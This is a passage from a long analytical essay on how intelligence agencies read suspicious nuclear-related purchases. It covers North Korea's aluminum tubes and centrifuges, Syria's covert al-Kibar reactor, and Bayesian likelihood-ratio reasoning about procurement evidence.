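The best-documented order came to light about six months after the American accusation. On 3 April 2003 a French cargo ship, the *Ville de Virgo*, left Hamburg with 214 aluminum tubes that the shippers had declared were for the Chinese aeronautics industry. Within hours, German intelligence officials discovered that the tubes were going to North Korea. French and German authorities seized them on 12 April. DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) places the seizure at the Egyptian port of Damietta, but according to a Der Spiegel account carried by SpaceWar, the cargo was stopped in Hamburg. That account gives the weight as 22 tonnes and the buyer as a North Korean company, Nam Chon Gang.

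German police arrested Hans-Werner Truppel, the head of a small company called Optronic. He went on trial in Stuttgart that October with two employees of a Hamburg shipping firm. Truppel's lawyers claimed entrapment because the authorities had at first approved the shipment, but the court immediately dismissed the claim. Der Spiegel also reported that Yun Ho Jin, a diplomat who represented North Korea at the IAEA, had contacted Optronic in the 1980s.

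Investigators found that the cargo was part of a scheme to buy up to 2,000 tubes, enough for perhaps 3,500 centrifuges, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Prairie Pundit's *North Korea's intentions demonstrated by their attempted purchases* (2003). AFP's *NKorea Obtains Aluminium Pipes From Russia For Uranium Program* (2005) reports that the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun put the German order at 200 tons and said North Korea had already obtained 150 tons from Russia. The seized tubes weighed about 100 kilograms each, so 200 tons would be nearly 2,000 tubes, which matches the Post's figure. If the Russian tubes were the same size, there were roughly 1,500, enough for about 2,500 centrifuges. The Russian figure is less certain than the German one because the Asahi relied on unnamed former American officials.

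### Casings and companion purchases

Analysts thought the Iraqi tubes were for rotors, but they linked the North Korean ones to the casing around the rotor. Albright (2007), in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, says the tubes were consistent with the outer casing of a P-2-type centrifuge, the more advanced of the designs that Khan's network had passed to Iran. Albright had been one of the first outsiders to dispute the claims about Iraq's tubes, so he was not inclined to assume that aluminum tubes were meant for centrifuges.

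He also says the tubes were made of 6000-series aluminum, the family of mostly uncontrolled alloys that the Malaysian factory SCOPE had used for Libya's casings. The Belfer Center's *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities*, by the physicist Hui Zhang, instead describes the tubes as "high-strength". If Albright is right about the alloy, the control list alone would probably not have stopped the cargo, so it mattered a great deal that German intelligence had identified the buyer.

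Such tubes are easy to buy internationally, so Albright thought them "not a reliable indicator" of a centrifuge plant by themselves. North Korea's other procurement made the case for centrifuges much stronger. Khan had supplied the country with about 20 centrifuges, which gave its engineers a design to copy. Zhang lists equipment suitable for feeding uranium gas into centrifuges and withdrawing it, and a 1999 attempt to buy two frequency converters from a Japanese firm. Four years later North Korea tried to buy three more. These may be the three power devices that left Kobe for Thailand the day after the *Ville de Virgo* sailed. The Japanese government said those devices were to go on to North Korea.

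This evidence shows fairly clearly that North Korea wanted centrifuges, but is weaker evidence that it was building thousands of them. The tubes were the only item analysts had seen it order in such quantity, and a few frequency converters would be enough only for an experiment or a small plant.

### From accusation to doubt

*N. Korea's Nuclear Plans Were No Secret* (Pincus, 2003) reports that analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, had concluded by November 2001 that North Korea had begun building an enrichment plant. American officials already believed that North Korea was cheating with centrifuges on some scale. According to Jeffrey Lewis in Arms Control Wonk (2014), the tube purchases of 2002 changed their estimate of the scale.

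In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang, and said afterward that the North Koreans had admitted to the program. A former senior official later said the transcript was less clear-cut. The CIA told Congress on 19 November that there was "clear evidence indicating the North has begun constructing a centrifuge facility". It thought the plant could be fully operational "as soon as mid-decade" and make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year. Albright says officials then told reporters it might be finished by the end of 2003 and make enough for up to six.

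The American accusation about uranium helped end the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium reactor in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. According to KPBS's *Questions Arise over 2002 CIA Report on N. Korea* (2007), President Bush cut off the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and eventually tested a bomb. North Korea also had its own reasons for each of these steps.

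No plant appeared, and in 2004 an American intelligence official told USA Today that the CIA was "not certain there even is" one. On 27 February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated American intelligence on North Korea, told a Senate committee that the agencies believed the program existed "at the mid-confidence level". According to AFP's *US Now Uncertain About North Korean Uranium Program* (2007), this term covers information that analysts interpret differently or have not fully corroborated. After an outcry, DeTrani said that all the agencies had "at least moderate confidence" that North Korea's past efforts to acquire an enrichment capability were continuing.

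Many people took this as a retreat from the whole accusation, but the agencies still stood by what they knew of the purchases. The Washington Times (2007) reported that at the same hearing DeTrani said North Korea had acquired enough material for "a production-scale capability of enriching uranium". Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, likewise said that North Korea had succeeded in buying parts, but that Washington did not know how far it had got with them.

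Albright's paper came out four days before the hearing, just after negotiators in Beijing had reached a new nuclear agreement with North Korea. He did not want the 2002 assessment to wreck the agreement. He argued that a large plant "likely does not exist; perhaps it never did", because nobody had seen large orders for the more sensitive parts. North Korea might have bought whatever it could and stored it, or it might have bought the tubes for somebody else, as one European intelligence agency had believed. It might also have planned a large plant and never built it.

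One Free Korea's *Some Questions for David Albright (Which He Won't Answer)* (2007) argued that the dispute over the tubes no longer mattered once Pakistanis had admitted selling North Korea complete centrifuges. That is a good answer to anyone who doubted that North Korea had a program, but Albright accepted that it had a small one. Getting about 20 machines from Pakistan is little evidence that North Korea could make thousands.

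### The hall at Yongbyon

North Korea announced in September 2009 that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. On 12 November 2010 it showed the result to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the U.S. weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. On each of his six previous visits, his hosts had denied enriching uranium. This time they took him to a second-floor observation deck at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site. He had expected a "couple of dozen" centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, but he saw more than a thousand.

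In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) reports that the chief process engineer told him there were 2,000 machines. Hecker could not count them all, but the figure is plausible. He saw six rows in each of two halls, each about 50 meters long, so 2,000 machines would stand about 30 centimeters apart, center to center. That leaves room for the casings, which he judged to be about 20 centimeters wide.

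The engineer said the plant could perform 8,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment capacity. Hecker calculated that this would produce up to 2 tonnes of reactor fuel a year, or up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium if the operators reconnected the machines. The engineer insisted that the plant was running, but Hecker could not check.

The machines fitted Albright's reading of the tubes. They had smooth aluminum casings, and the engineer said the rotors were made of an alloy containing iron, so Hecker inferred that the machines were probably P-2s with maraging steel rotors. This doesn't prove that the Russian tubes ended up in the hall. The engineer claimed that North Korea had made every component itself, although he gave no clear answer when Hecker asked about the equipment and bearings this would have required.

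The visit doesn't show that the CIA's forecast was right either. Hecker recognized the building as a former fuel-rod workshop he had visited in February 2008, and his hosts said they had begun converting it in April 2009, so it was not the plant the CIA had described in 2002. However, a country without much experience could hardly have made and installed 2,000 centrifuges in 19 months. According to Crail's *N. Korea Judged to Have More Enrichment Sites*, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee in February 2011 that North Korea had probably been working on enrichment for some time and probably had other sites.

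If one of those sites was already under construction in 2002, the CIA may have been closer to the truth than its critics thought. Khan claimed that North Korea might have had 3,000 or more centrifuges by that year, according to Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program*. He was in a position to know, but he often told self-serving stories, and nobody has publicly confirmed this claim.

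Nothing in the purchases indicated where the plant was. American officials admitted in the 2000s that they did not know where the program was based, and analysts had photographed the site from space without noticing the hall in the middle of it that Hecker saw.

### What North Korea has now

*Revisiting Kangsong* (Albright, 2018) describes a suspected second plant near Pyongyang, which Albright had made public that May. The IAEA, whose inspectors North Korea expelled in 2009, now counts the site, usually spelled Kangson, as an enrichment plant. In a report of 28 August 2026, it added a third, a two-story building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. According to ExchangeMonitor (2026), the agency identified the building by comparing satellite images with North Korean state media photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit in June.

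The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports VERTIC's estimate that the three plants together can do about 90,900 separative work units a year, enough for about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. That capacity is more than eleven times what Hecker heard about in 2010. VERTIC's figure is an outsider's estimate, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in April that increases were "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

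### Beside Iraq's tubes

| | Iraq | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Match to a known centrifuge part | No known rotor had both the width and the wall thickness | Consistent with the casing of a P-2, a design Khan's network sold |
| Companion purchases | Magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, all with other likely uses | Complete centrifuges from Khan, frequency converters, equipment for handling uranium gas |
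| Innocent explanation | Same alloy and dimensions as a rocket Iraq had declared in 1996 | Chinese aircraft, which was false; later, a missile factory |

The centrifuges from Khan are the most important difference. Many factories might order wide aluminum tubes, but few also own P-2 centrifuges. Iraq's engineers had no working centrifuge that their tubes would fit.

Inferring from a lack of companion purchases that a country had no centrifuge plant worked well for Iraq but less well for North Korea. Analysts saw no large Iraqi orders for bearings or casings, and there was indeed no plant. Albright reasoned in the same way about North Korea in 2007, and Zhang still found no recent sign of large-scale buying in June 2009, two months after workers had reportedly begun converting the hall at Yongbyon. North Korea may have bought the sensitive parts through China without anyone noticing, or made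 them itself. Hecker admitted that outsiders had "little knowledge" of what its workshops could do, so the absence of orders was weak evidence.

North Korea offered its best innocent explanation late. Its officials let American specialists examine some of the tubes at a missile factory, and told Hecker in 2008 that this proved there was no enrichment program (Hecker 2011). Albright had taken the possibility seriously, saying in November 2007 that the tubes had to be cut in half and shaped to make casings, and that untouched ones could "shatter the argument" (press report quoted in emptywheel's *The Axis of False Intelligence Claims*, 2007). But intact tubes at a missile factory would show only that North Korea had not yet used those particular tubes for centrifuges. It could have been storing them for later, and a purchase of 150 tons would have left many others to account for. Iraq's explanation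 was much easier to check, because inspectors had already seen tens of thousands of matching tubes and the rockets made from them.

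## Why did purchases not expose Syria's reactor at al-Kibar?

While North Korea was buying centrifuge tubes for itself, it was also helping Syria build a reactor that could make plutonium for bombs. Western agencies saw some of the buying, and by 2003 American analysts thought the two countries were probably working together on something nuclear. They did not learn that it was a reactor until the spring of 2007, when they obtained photographs from inside the nearly finished building.

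### The building by the Euphrates

The reactor stood in a canyon in Syria's eastern desert, near a place American officials call al-Kibar. The IAEA calls the site Dair Alzour, after the province. Much of the public detail comes from *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a transcript of American officials briefing reporters seven months after Israel bombed the site. The officials said construction had probably begun in 2001.

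The reactor was the same type as North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, which uses carbon dioxide gas to carry away heat and graphite to slow neutrons. According to the officials, only North Korea had built such a reactor in the previous 35 years. Both reactors had similar arrangements of control rod and fuel tubes at the top. The IAEA's later assessment, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), estimated that the Syrian reactor would have produced at least 25 megawatts of heat, about the same as Yongbyon. No power lines ran from the site, so the reactor was not meant to generate electricity.

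Syria hid the reactor's resemblance to Yongbyon by adding thin outer walls and a light false roof once the main hall was finished. A mound of earth blocked the view from the bottom of the canyon. Syria pumped river water to an underground tank instead of building a cooling tower like Yongbyon's, which would have been easy to see from above. It also buried the site's electrical equipment. A satellite analyst would have seen a large, plain building with none of the usual signs of a reactor.

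Israeli aircraft destroyed the building early on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. The Syrians removed equipment at night and under tarpaulins. They blew up the remains on 10 October and covered the site with earth.

### What Syria and North Korea bought

Some of the purchases went through Namchongang Trading (also spelled Nam Chon Gang), the North Korean company that had ordered the aluminum tubes from Germany. *North Korea Funneled Reactor Parts to Damascus* (Wright and Warrick, 2008) reports that the company bought key materials in China and probably Europe and secretly moved them to al-Kibar. According to the article, Western agencies tracked the company's employees and purchases to Syria in 2003. The American officials added that in 2002 North Koreans had been buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria. That year North Korea also sought a component for a gas-cooled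 reactor.

Syria ordered other goods suitable for a reactor. *IAEA Report on Syria* (Albright and Brannan, 2009) lists the explanations Syria gave when inspectors asked about them.

| Goods | Possible use at al-Kibar | Syria's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large quantities of graphite | Slowing neutrons in the core | The Syrian steel industry |
| Large quantities of barite (barium sulfate) | Making concrete that blocks radiation | Radiation therapy rooms in hospitals |
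| Water pumps | Cooling | Civil water treatment |

Pumps attract no attention, and steelmakers use a lot of graphite in their furnaces. Only very pure graphite is on the nuclear control lists, and it is unclear how pure Syria's was. The graphite particles that inspectors later found at the site were too small to test for purity.

The barite is the best clue of the three, because the buyer was Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, which bought it from 2002 to 2006. The shipping papers said it was for filtering acid, but Syria told inspectors it was for a hospital project. After Israel bombed the site, the commission asked the supplier to stop deliveries and left the remainder uncollected, although a hospital project or an acid plant would probably still have needed it.

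But nobody could have noticed either of these oddities before September 2007. The acid story was believable because the IAEA had helped Syria build a pilot plant at Homs for purifying phosphoric acid. It became suspicious only when inspectors compared it with Syria's later answer. The commission stopped the deliveries only after the reactor had been destroyed.

### When a government is the supplier

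Khan's network depended on private firms, but Syria got what was hardest to obtain, including the reactor's design and people who knew how to build it, from North Korea, which wanted the deal kept secret. North Korea does not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it had no duty to tell other suppliers about its sales. Senior staff from Yongbyon visited Syria several times before construction began, and the knowledge they brought did not have to be declared to customs. American officials believed that North Korea also sent a cargo in 2006, probably to al-Kibar.

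A supplier like North Korea can provide even goods that the control lists cover. Albright describes an English-language leaflet, in circulation before 2018, in which North Korea offered nuclear-grade graphite for sale. The leaflet is too late to show where Syria got its graphite, but a customer of North Korea might not have needed to approach a supplier that required a license.

North Korea still had to buy some things abroad, and its own weapons program helped to disguise these purchases. Anyone who saw Namchongang ordering nuclear equipment would have assumed that it was for North Korea, which was sometimes true, as with the German tubes. The reactor component of 2002 could easily have been taken for a North Korean purchase too, because the country was about to restart its own frozen gas-cooled reactor.

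The purchases, together with the visits, did give American agencies reason to suspect a joint nuclear project, although the officials said they reached that judgment in 2003 mainly because of who was involved. The agencies could not tell what the project was or where in Syria to look.

### How the photographs settled it

In 2005 the agencies received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Dair Alzour region. Analysts found the building in satellite images but could not work out its purpose. The only good older images showed it with the outside already complete. The satellites had evidently not taken a clear picture while the building still looked like the Yongbyon reactor, and nobody had yet had a reason to ask for one.

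The dozens of photographs that arrived in the spring of 2007 covered that period. They were taken by hand inside and outside the building at different stages of the work. By matching the windows, doors and a ventilation duct to satellite images, analysts showed that the reactor in the photographs was inside the building they had been watching.

The officials refused to say where the photographs came from. David Makovsky wrote in the New Yorker in 2012 that agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had copied them in Vienna from a computer belonging to Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. Der Spiegel had reported in 2009 that Israeli agents put spyware on a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel in late 2006. The accounts differ on the place and date, but in both the decisive evidence came from a Syrian official's computer.

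### Low confidence, and the memory of Iraq

American intelligence agencies told President Bush they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work, and medium confidence that North Korea was helping to build this reactor. They had low confidence that the reactor was meant to supply a weapons program, because they had found no other parts of one. In particular, they knew of no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar to extract the plutonium.

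The officials insisted that "low confidence" described how much evidence they had, not doubt about the conclusion. They believed the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other reason for Syria to take such a risk. The White House's public *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) was firmer, citing "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

One official said that the practice of separating evidence from assessment came from "lessons learned", and he was very probably thinking of Iraq. In 2007 the agencies had far stronger evidence than Iraq's tubes. Syria had a nearly finished reactor that was good for little except making plutonium, but the agencies reported low confidence about its purpose. "Low confidence" was accurate by their definition, but a president deciding whether to go to war might reasonably hear it as "probably not".

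A second possible explanation for the missing reprocessing plant was that Syria was hosting the reactor for North Korea, which could reprocess the fuel at home. The agencies considered this but concluded that the reactor was for Syria and that North Korea was helping for money.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush writes in *Decision Points* (2010) that he told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless US intelligence agencies would say it had a weapons program. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted an American strike. He recalls in *In My Time* (2011) that when Bush asked a meeting whether anyone agreed with the vice president, no one raised a hand, and he blames this partly on the bad intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

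Both men were defending their own positions in these books, but they agree that the failure over Iraq mattered. It was probably not the only reason against an American strike, since American troops were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and an attack could have started another war. The administration considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to get the reactor dismantled. Israel thought this inadequate and attacked without asking for American approval.

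Iraq also affected how outsiders received the news about al-Kibar. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the story emerged mainly through leaks from American and Israeli officials. Joseph Cirincione, an arms control expert, doubted it and compared the leaks to those before the Iraq war. His suspicion was understandable, but the leaks about the reactor were broadly right.

### Syria's denial and the IAEA's finding

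Syria said the building had been a missile-related military one. It argued that a reactor there was impossible because the area lacked reliable electricity and treated water, and the country had too few trained people. It let the IAEA visit the site once, in June 2008, and then stopped cooperating on the question. The agency complained that governments had told it about the site too late, and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

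Inspectors found particles of processed natural uranium at the site. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought their shape and distribution made this unlikely. Syria's explanation for the pumps was even weaker. It said they had supplied a water treatment plant about five kilometers away, but no pipe connected them to the plant until Syria laid one after the bombing. The pumps had enough capacity to cool a 25-megawatt reactor, and a missile building would not have needed them.

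In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported the country to the UN Security Council. The agency still couldn't determine the purpose of three other sites suspected of having links to the reactor.

### What inspectors have learned since Assad fell

The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 agreed to let inspectors into the suspected sites. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that samples from places linked to the reactor contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). In July 2026 Syria told the agency about a site it had never declared. Inspectors had to "tear down walls" there to reach the hidden material, according to Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian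 reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

IAEA inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026) reports that 55 tonnes were in fuel rods, roughly what a reactor the size of Yongbyon holds. The IAEA also established that the fuel had been made in Syria. In 2008 American officials declined to say where Syria would have got its uranium, and the source is still partly unknown. Inspectors who visited the Homs plant in 2004 saw only some hundreds of kilograms of uranium concentrate, so Syria probably got most of its uranium elsewhere.

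Some outsiders had suspected that the fuel existed. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2013) discussed 50 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal. Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026) reports that Israel had been watching a storage site for two years.

The IAEA's new report linked one of the three other sites to "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). This makes it more likely that Syria wanted the plutonium for a bomb. It also suggests that American analysts may have found no reprocessing plant in 2007 because Syria had not yet built one. Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" but said the old government's intentions "cannot be judged", according to Murphy's *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

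On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board ended its finding against Syria, although excavation at the reactor continues. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* mentions both graphite and uranium among the materials Syria plans to keep. If inspectors can test the graphite's purity and trace its seller, they may be able to tell whether Syria's graphite orders were really for its steel industry.

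## How much can a purchase prove?

Nearly every suspicious order had at least two possible uses. Syria's graphite could have gone to steelworks, and Iraq's aluminum tubes could have become rockets. Showing that an item would suit a bomb program therefore proves little by itself. An analyst also has to ask how often a buyer without such a program would order the same thing.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

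The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a country with a secret centrifuge program would place a certain order 60 percent of the time, and a country without one would place it 20 percent of the time, the order has a likelihood ratio of three. Evidence with a ratio of one is equally probable either way, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. A purchase is diagnostic if its ratio is far from one.

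An analyst's conclusion should also depend on the base rate, which is how common the suspected activity is apart from the new evidence. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with that evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20 percent chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

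An order with a likelihood ratio of three raises odds of 0.25 (a probability of 20 percent) to 0.75 (43 percent). The same order raises a probability of 1 percent to only about 3 percent.

Nobody can look up the base rate for a single country, so sensible analysts could have started from quite different estimates, depending on how much weight they gave to Iraq's secret program before 1991 and to the lack of firm evidence since.

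### What the tubes were worth

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. I assume a 20 percent chance that Iraq had a centrifuge program, and a 30 percent chance that such a program would have ordered tubes like these. Iraq's rocket factory existed whether or not there was a program, and *r* is the chance that the rocket makers would have placed such an order.

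Without a centrifuge program, the probability of seeing the order is *r*. With one, the order fails to appear only if neither group places it, so the probability is 1 − 0.7 × (1 − *r*). The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first.

| Chance that rocket makers would place the order (*r*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a centrifuge program after the order |
|---|---|---|
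| 0.01 | 31 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 21% |

The other assumptions matter much less once *r* is large. With *r* at 0.5, doubling the chance that a centrifuge program would order the tubes, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises the final probability only from 25 to 29 percent. With that chance at 0.3, an analyst who started at 50 percent would end at 57 percent.

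When the Army's rocket analysts called a rocket use "highly unlikely", they were in effect choosing the top row. An exact value for *r* was unavailable, but anyone could have found out whether it was closer to 0.01 or 0.5. Iraq had a rocket of exactly this size, and its old stock of tubes was corroding. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq says that on this question "the critical facts were known or knowable".

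The strict tolerances are the best argument for a smaller *r*, since few rocket makers would ask for such precision. But a centrifuge program would also have been unlikely to ask for it, because it would have had to cut those precise surfaces away. Since the tolerances are improbable under both explanations, they may leave the ratio about where it was.

The tubes are still not evidence against a centrifuge program. The ratio in the table never falls below one, because a program can only add to the orders that rocket makers would place anyway. Someone who learned about the rocket should have gone back to a roughly 20 percent probability of a program, not to zero. So the Energy Department was consistent in holding both that the tubes were for rockets and that Iraq was rebuilding its program. Its mistake was relying on thin evidence for the second claim.

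### Five tests for an order

An analyst can't observe the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio and has to estimate them from the details of the order. Five comparisons help.

The more closely an order matches a product the buyer already makes, the more likely the buyer would have placed it without a secret program. Iraq's tubes matched its rockets in alloy, diameter, length and wall thickness. The Army's center later conceded in written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee that lightweight rockets of this family "typically use 7075-T6 aluminum". Syria's pumps fit their stated use poorly, because they had no connection to the water plant they supposedly served when Israel bombed the site.

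A purchase is stronger evidence when the item closely matches the suspected use. North Korea's tubes fitted a centrifuge design it already had, while Iraq's matched no known rotor. The test is whether a centrifuge builder would choose the item, not just whether he could use it. In 2002 the CIA reminded policymakers that all the agencies agreed the tubes *could* serve in centrifuges. That was true, but it showed only that a centrifuge program might have ordered them. According to the commission, many CIA and DIA analysts nevertheless took this consensus as the evidence that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program.

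**Companion purchases.** A centrifuge plant needs many kinds of equipment, so orders for several of them together are stronger evidence than an order for one. Iraq looked worse on this test than on the others. One front company involved in the first tube purchase was also looking for high-speed spin-testing machines, and another company that dealt in the tubes was looking for balancing machines. Centrifuge builders need both. But Iraq's purchasing companies worked for a whole arms industry, which had other rotating machinery to test, and both sources on the magnet factory linked it to missiles. The missing orders for casings and bearings also pointed away from centrifuges.

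When Iran's private contractor went from buying 150 magnets to seeking tens of thousands, the likelihood ratio of his orders rose from modest to very high. Quantity is informative only when compared with what an innocent user would need, so Iraq's order for 60,000 tubes was weak evidence.

Hiding a purchase is evidence of a centrifuge program only if an innocent buyer would be less likely to hide it. Suppose a centrifuge builder would hide a purchase 95 percent of the time, and an honest manufacturer in a country free to trade would do so 5 percent of the time. A false end-use declaration would then have a likelihood ratio of 19. Under the sanctions on Iraq, a rocket maker could not legally import the tubes either. If a rocket maker would hide the purchase 80 percent of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2.

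Analysts therefore learned little from the stories Iraq's agents told about car pulleys and race-car parts. Conflicting stories were stronger evidence in Syria's case, because Syria faced no UN embargo when its atomic energy commission was buying barite.

Concealment can also make a covert program's order look ordinary, because a careful program will buy in the name of a believable customer with a believable need. This is a reason to give an ordinary-looking order a likelihood ratio slightly below one instead of treating it as proof of innocence. It doesn't justify counting ordinary appearance as a sign of guilt, because then no order could lower suspicion.

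### Evidence that shares a source

Two pieces of evidence are independent if, once you know whether there is a program, learning one doesn't change how likely the other is. An analyst can then multiply their likelihood ratios. Two independent reports with a ratio of three each have a joint ratio of nine, which raises a 20 percent probability to 69 percent. If the second report merely repeats the first, the joint ratio is still three, and the probability rises only to 43 percent.

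Such mistakes grow quickly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from the informant code-named Curveball, who invented Iraq's mobile biological weapons plants. If an analyst gave each of 100 such reports a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and multiplied the ratios together, a 20 percent suspicion would rise to more than 99.9 percent, even though every report depended on the honesty of the same man.

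The Niger uranium story had the same weakness on a smaller scale. The CIA's three reports all came from one foreign service and relied on the forged documents. They also seemed to fit separate reporting from 1999 that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican was planning a trip to Niger. The trip was real, but the ambassador later said he had gone to invite Niger's president to Iraq. A true detail like this makes a forged document more believable without confirming its claims about uranium.

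Separate observations can also depend on a shared assumption. The CIA and the DIA thought that the tubes' composition, dimensions, cost and tolerances all went far beyond what a non-nuclear use required. These four judgments were not independent, because each relied on a belief about what rockets need, and the Army's specialists had not looked up the rocket in question. If they had, that one check would have removed the suspicion about at least the composition and the dimensions.

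Companion purchases can overlap in this way too, even when the reports about them come from unrelated informants. If one company buys for all of a country's missile factories, magnets, machine tools and strong aluminum will tend to appear together in its orders even if the country has no centrifuge program. An analyst should compare the whole list with what the missile industry would order and assign the list a single ratio.

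Weak clues can still add up if they are independent. Researchers who study North Korea's program through its technical and political publications told MIT News that "no one finding is significant", but that many findings linked in time and function reveal an emerging capability. To decide where to look, they studied propaganda, leaders' travel schedules and official commendations of workers. This is a sensible way to find activity that leaves no import records. However, all the material comes from one government, which decides what to print, so there are fewer independent clues than findings.

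### Comparing rival explanations

Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA, developed analysis of competing hypotheses, a method meant to bring this kind of comparison into ordinary analysis without the arithmetic. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) recommends listing the possible explanations in a group whose members think differently, because people are poor at coming up with all of them alone. The analysts then draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and ask which items help to tell the hypotheses apart. Heuer calls this quality diagnosticity, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio far from one.

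An analyst who filled in such a table for the tubes would have set aside "strong enough for a centrifuge", because it was consistent with both rockets and rotors, and kept "same dimensions as the Nasser 81" as strong evidence for rockets.

Dhami and colleagues asked 50 analysts from a British intelligence organization to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The 25 who used the method had half a day's training in it. Everyone received the tribes' shares of the population and 12 clues, with the probability of each clue in each tribe, so Bayes' rule gave a correct answer.

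The trained analysts did no better in any meaningful way, with 36 percent choosing the right tribe against 33 percent of the untrained analysts. Random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. Only 12 percent of the trained group used the population shares, which are the base rates, compared with 52 percent of the untrained group. Heuer's method has no step for base rates, which is a serious weakness. The training did make analysts more likely to consider how diagnostic each clue was (80 percent against 32), but 9 of the 25 trained analysts gave a final answer that did not match their own table.

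The analysts in the experiment had only about 14 months' experience on average. Because the task supplied every hypothesis in advance, it also couldn't test how well the method pushes people to think of explanations they would have missed, which may be its best feature. That feature would have mattered for Iraq's calutrons. Earlier studies don't settle the question, because they were smaller and several had no proper comparison group. In one, with 24 participants, the method reduced bias among people with no analysis experience but not among those with some.

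Every agency had considered that the tubes might be for rockets, so a missing hypothesis was not the problem. The Army's analysts would have entered "highly unlikely" in the rocket column, and that wrong entry would have made the table's answer wrong too. The best argument for the method is that an empty box might have prompted somebody to ask for the rocket's dimensions.

Britain's Defence Intelligence has moved partway toward Bayes' rule. Dhami and colleagues report that its handbook tells analysts to ask, "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would this evidence be?" That is the right question, but the handbook then has analysts convert each answer to a score and add up the scores, when they should multiply the probabilities of independent evidence. Adding can let several weak items outweigh a decisive one, such as a clue that is nearly impossible under one hypothesis.

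### Orders that nobody saw

The likelihood ratio for an absent purchase is the chance of seeing nothing if there is a program, divided by the chance of seeing nothing if there is not. With the same illustrative numbers for Iraq, seeing no tube order would have lowered the estimate only from 20 percent to 15, because a program would have had a 70 percent chance of placing no such order. If analysts had a 90 percent chance of noticing a centrifuge plant's orders for bearings and casings, and saw none, the estimate would fall from 20 percent to about 2.

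The result depends on how likely outsiders are to detect a program that exists. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thinks a secret centrifuge program is extremely hard to detect. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state can now make a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help and without materials that governments could control. His evidence comes from the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and from declassified American and British government studies.

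Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by Kemp's count, 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that his study also drew on talks with technical directors from nearly a dozen national programs, including Pakistan's and Iran's. He concluded that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should do more to address the reasons states want the bomb.

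If he is right, a clean import record shows little about whether a country is enriching uranium. A suspicious order would also be somewhat weaker evidence, because fewer programs would need to place one. In the tubes calculation with *r* at 0.01, cutting the chance that a program places the order from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the result from 88 percent to 73 percent.

Others reached a similar view. In *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 volume that includes a chapter by Kemp, Sokolski accepts that basic centrifuges are good enough to make bombs and fairly easy to hide from inspectors. The former diplomat Peter Jenkins was also sympathetic, but in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* he points out that Americans have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict technology or reduce demand for weapons, and he doubts that one article will end the argument.

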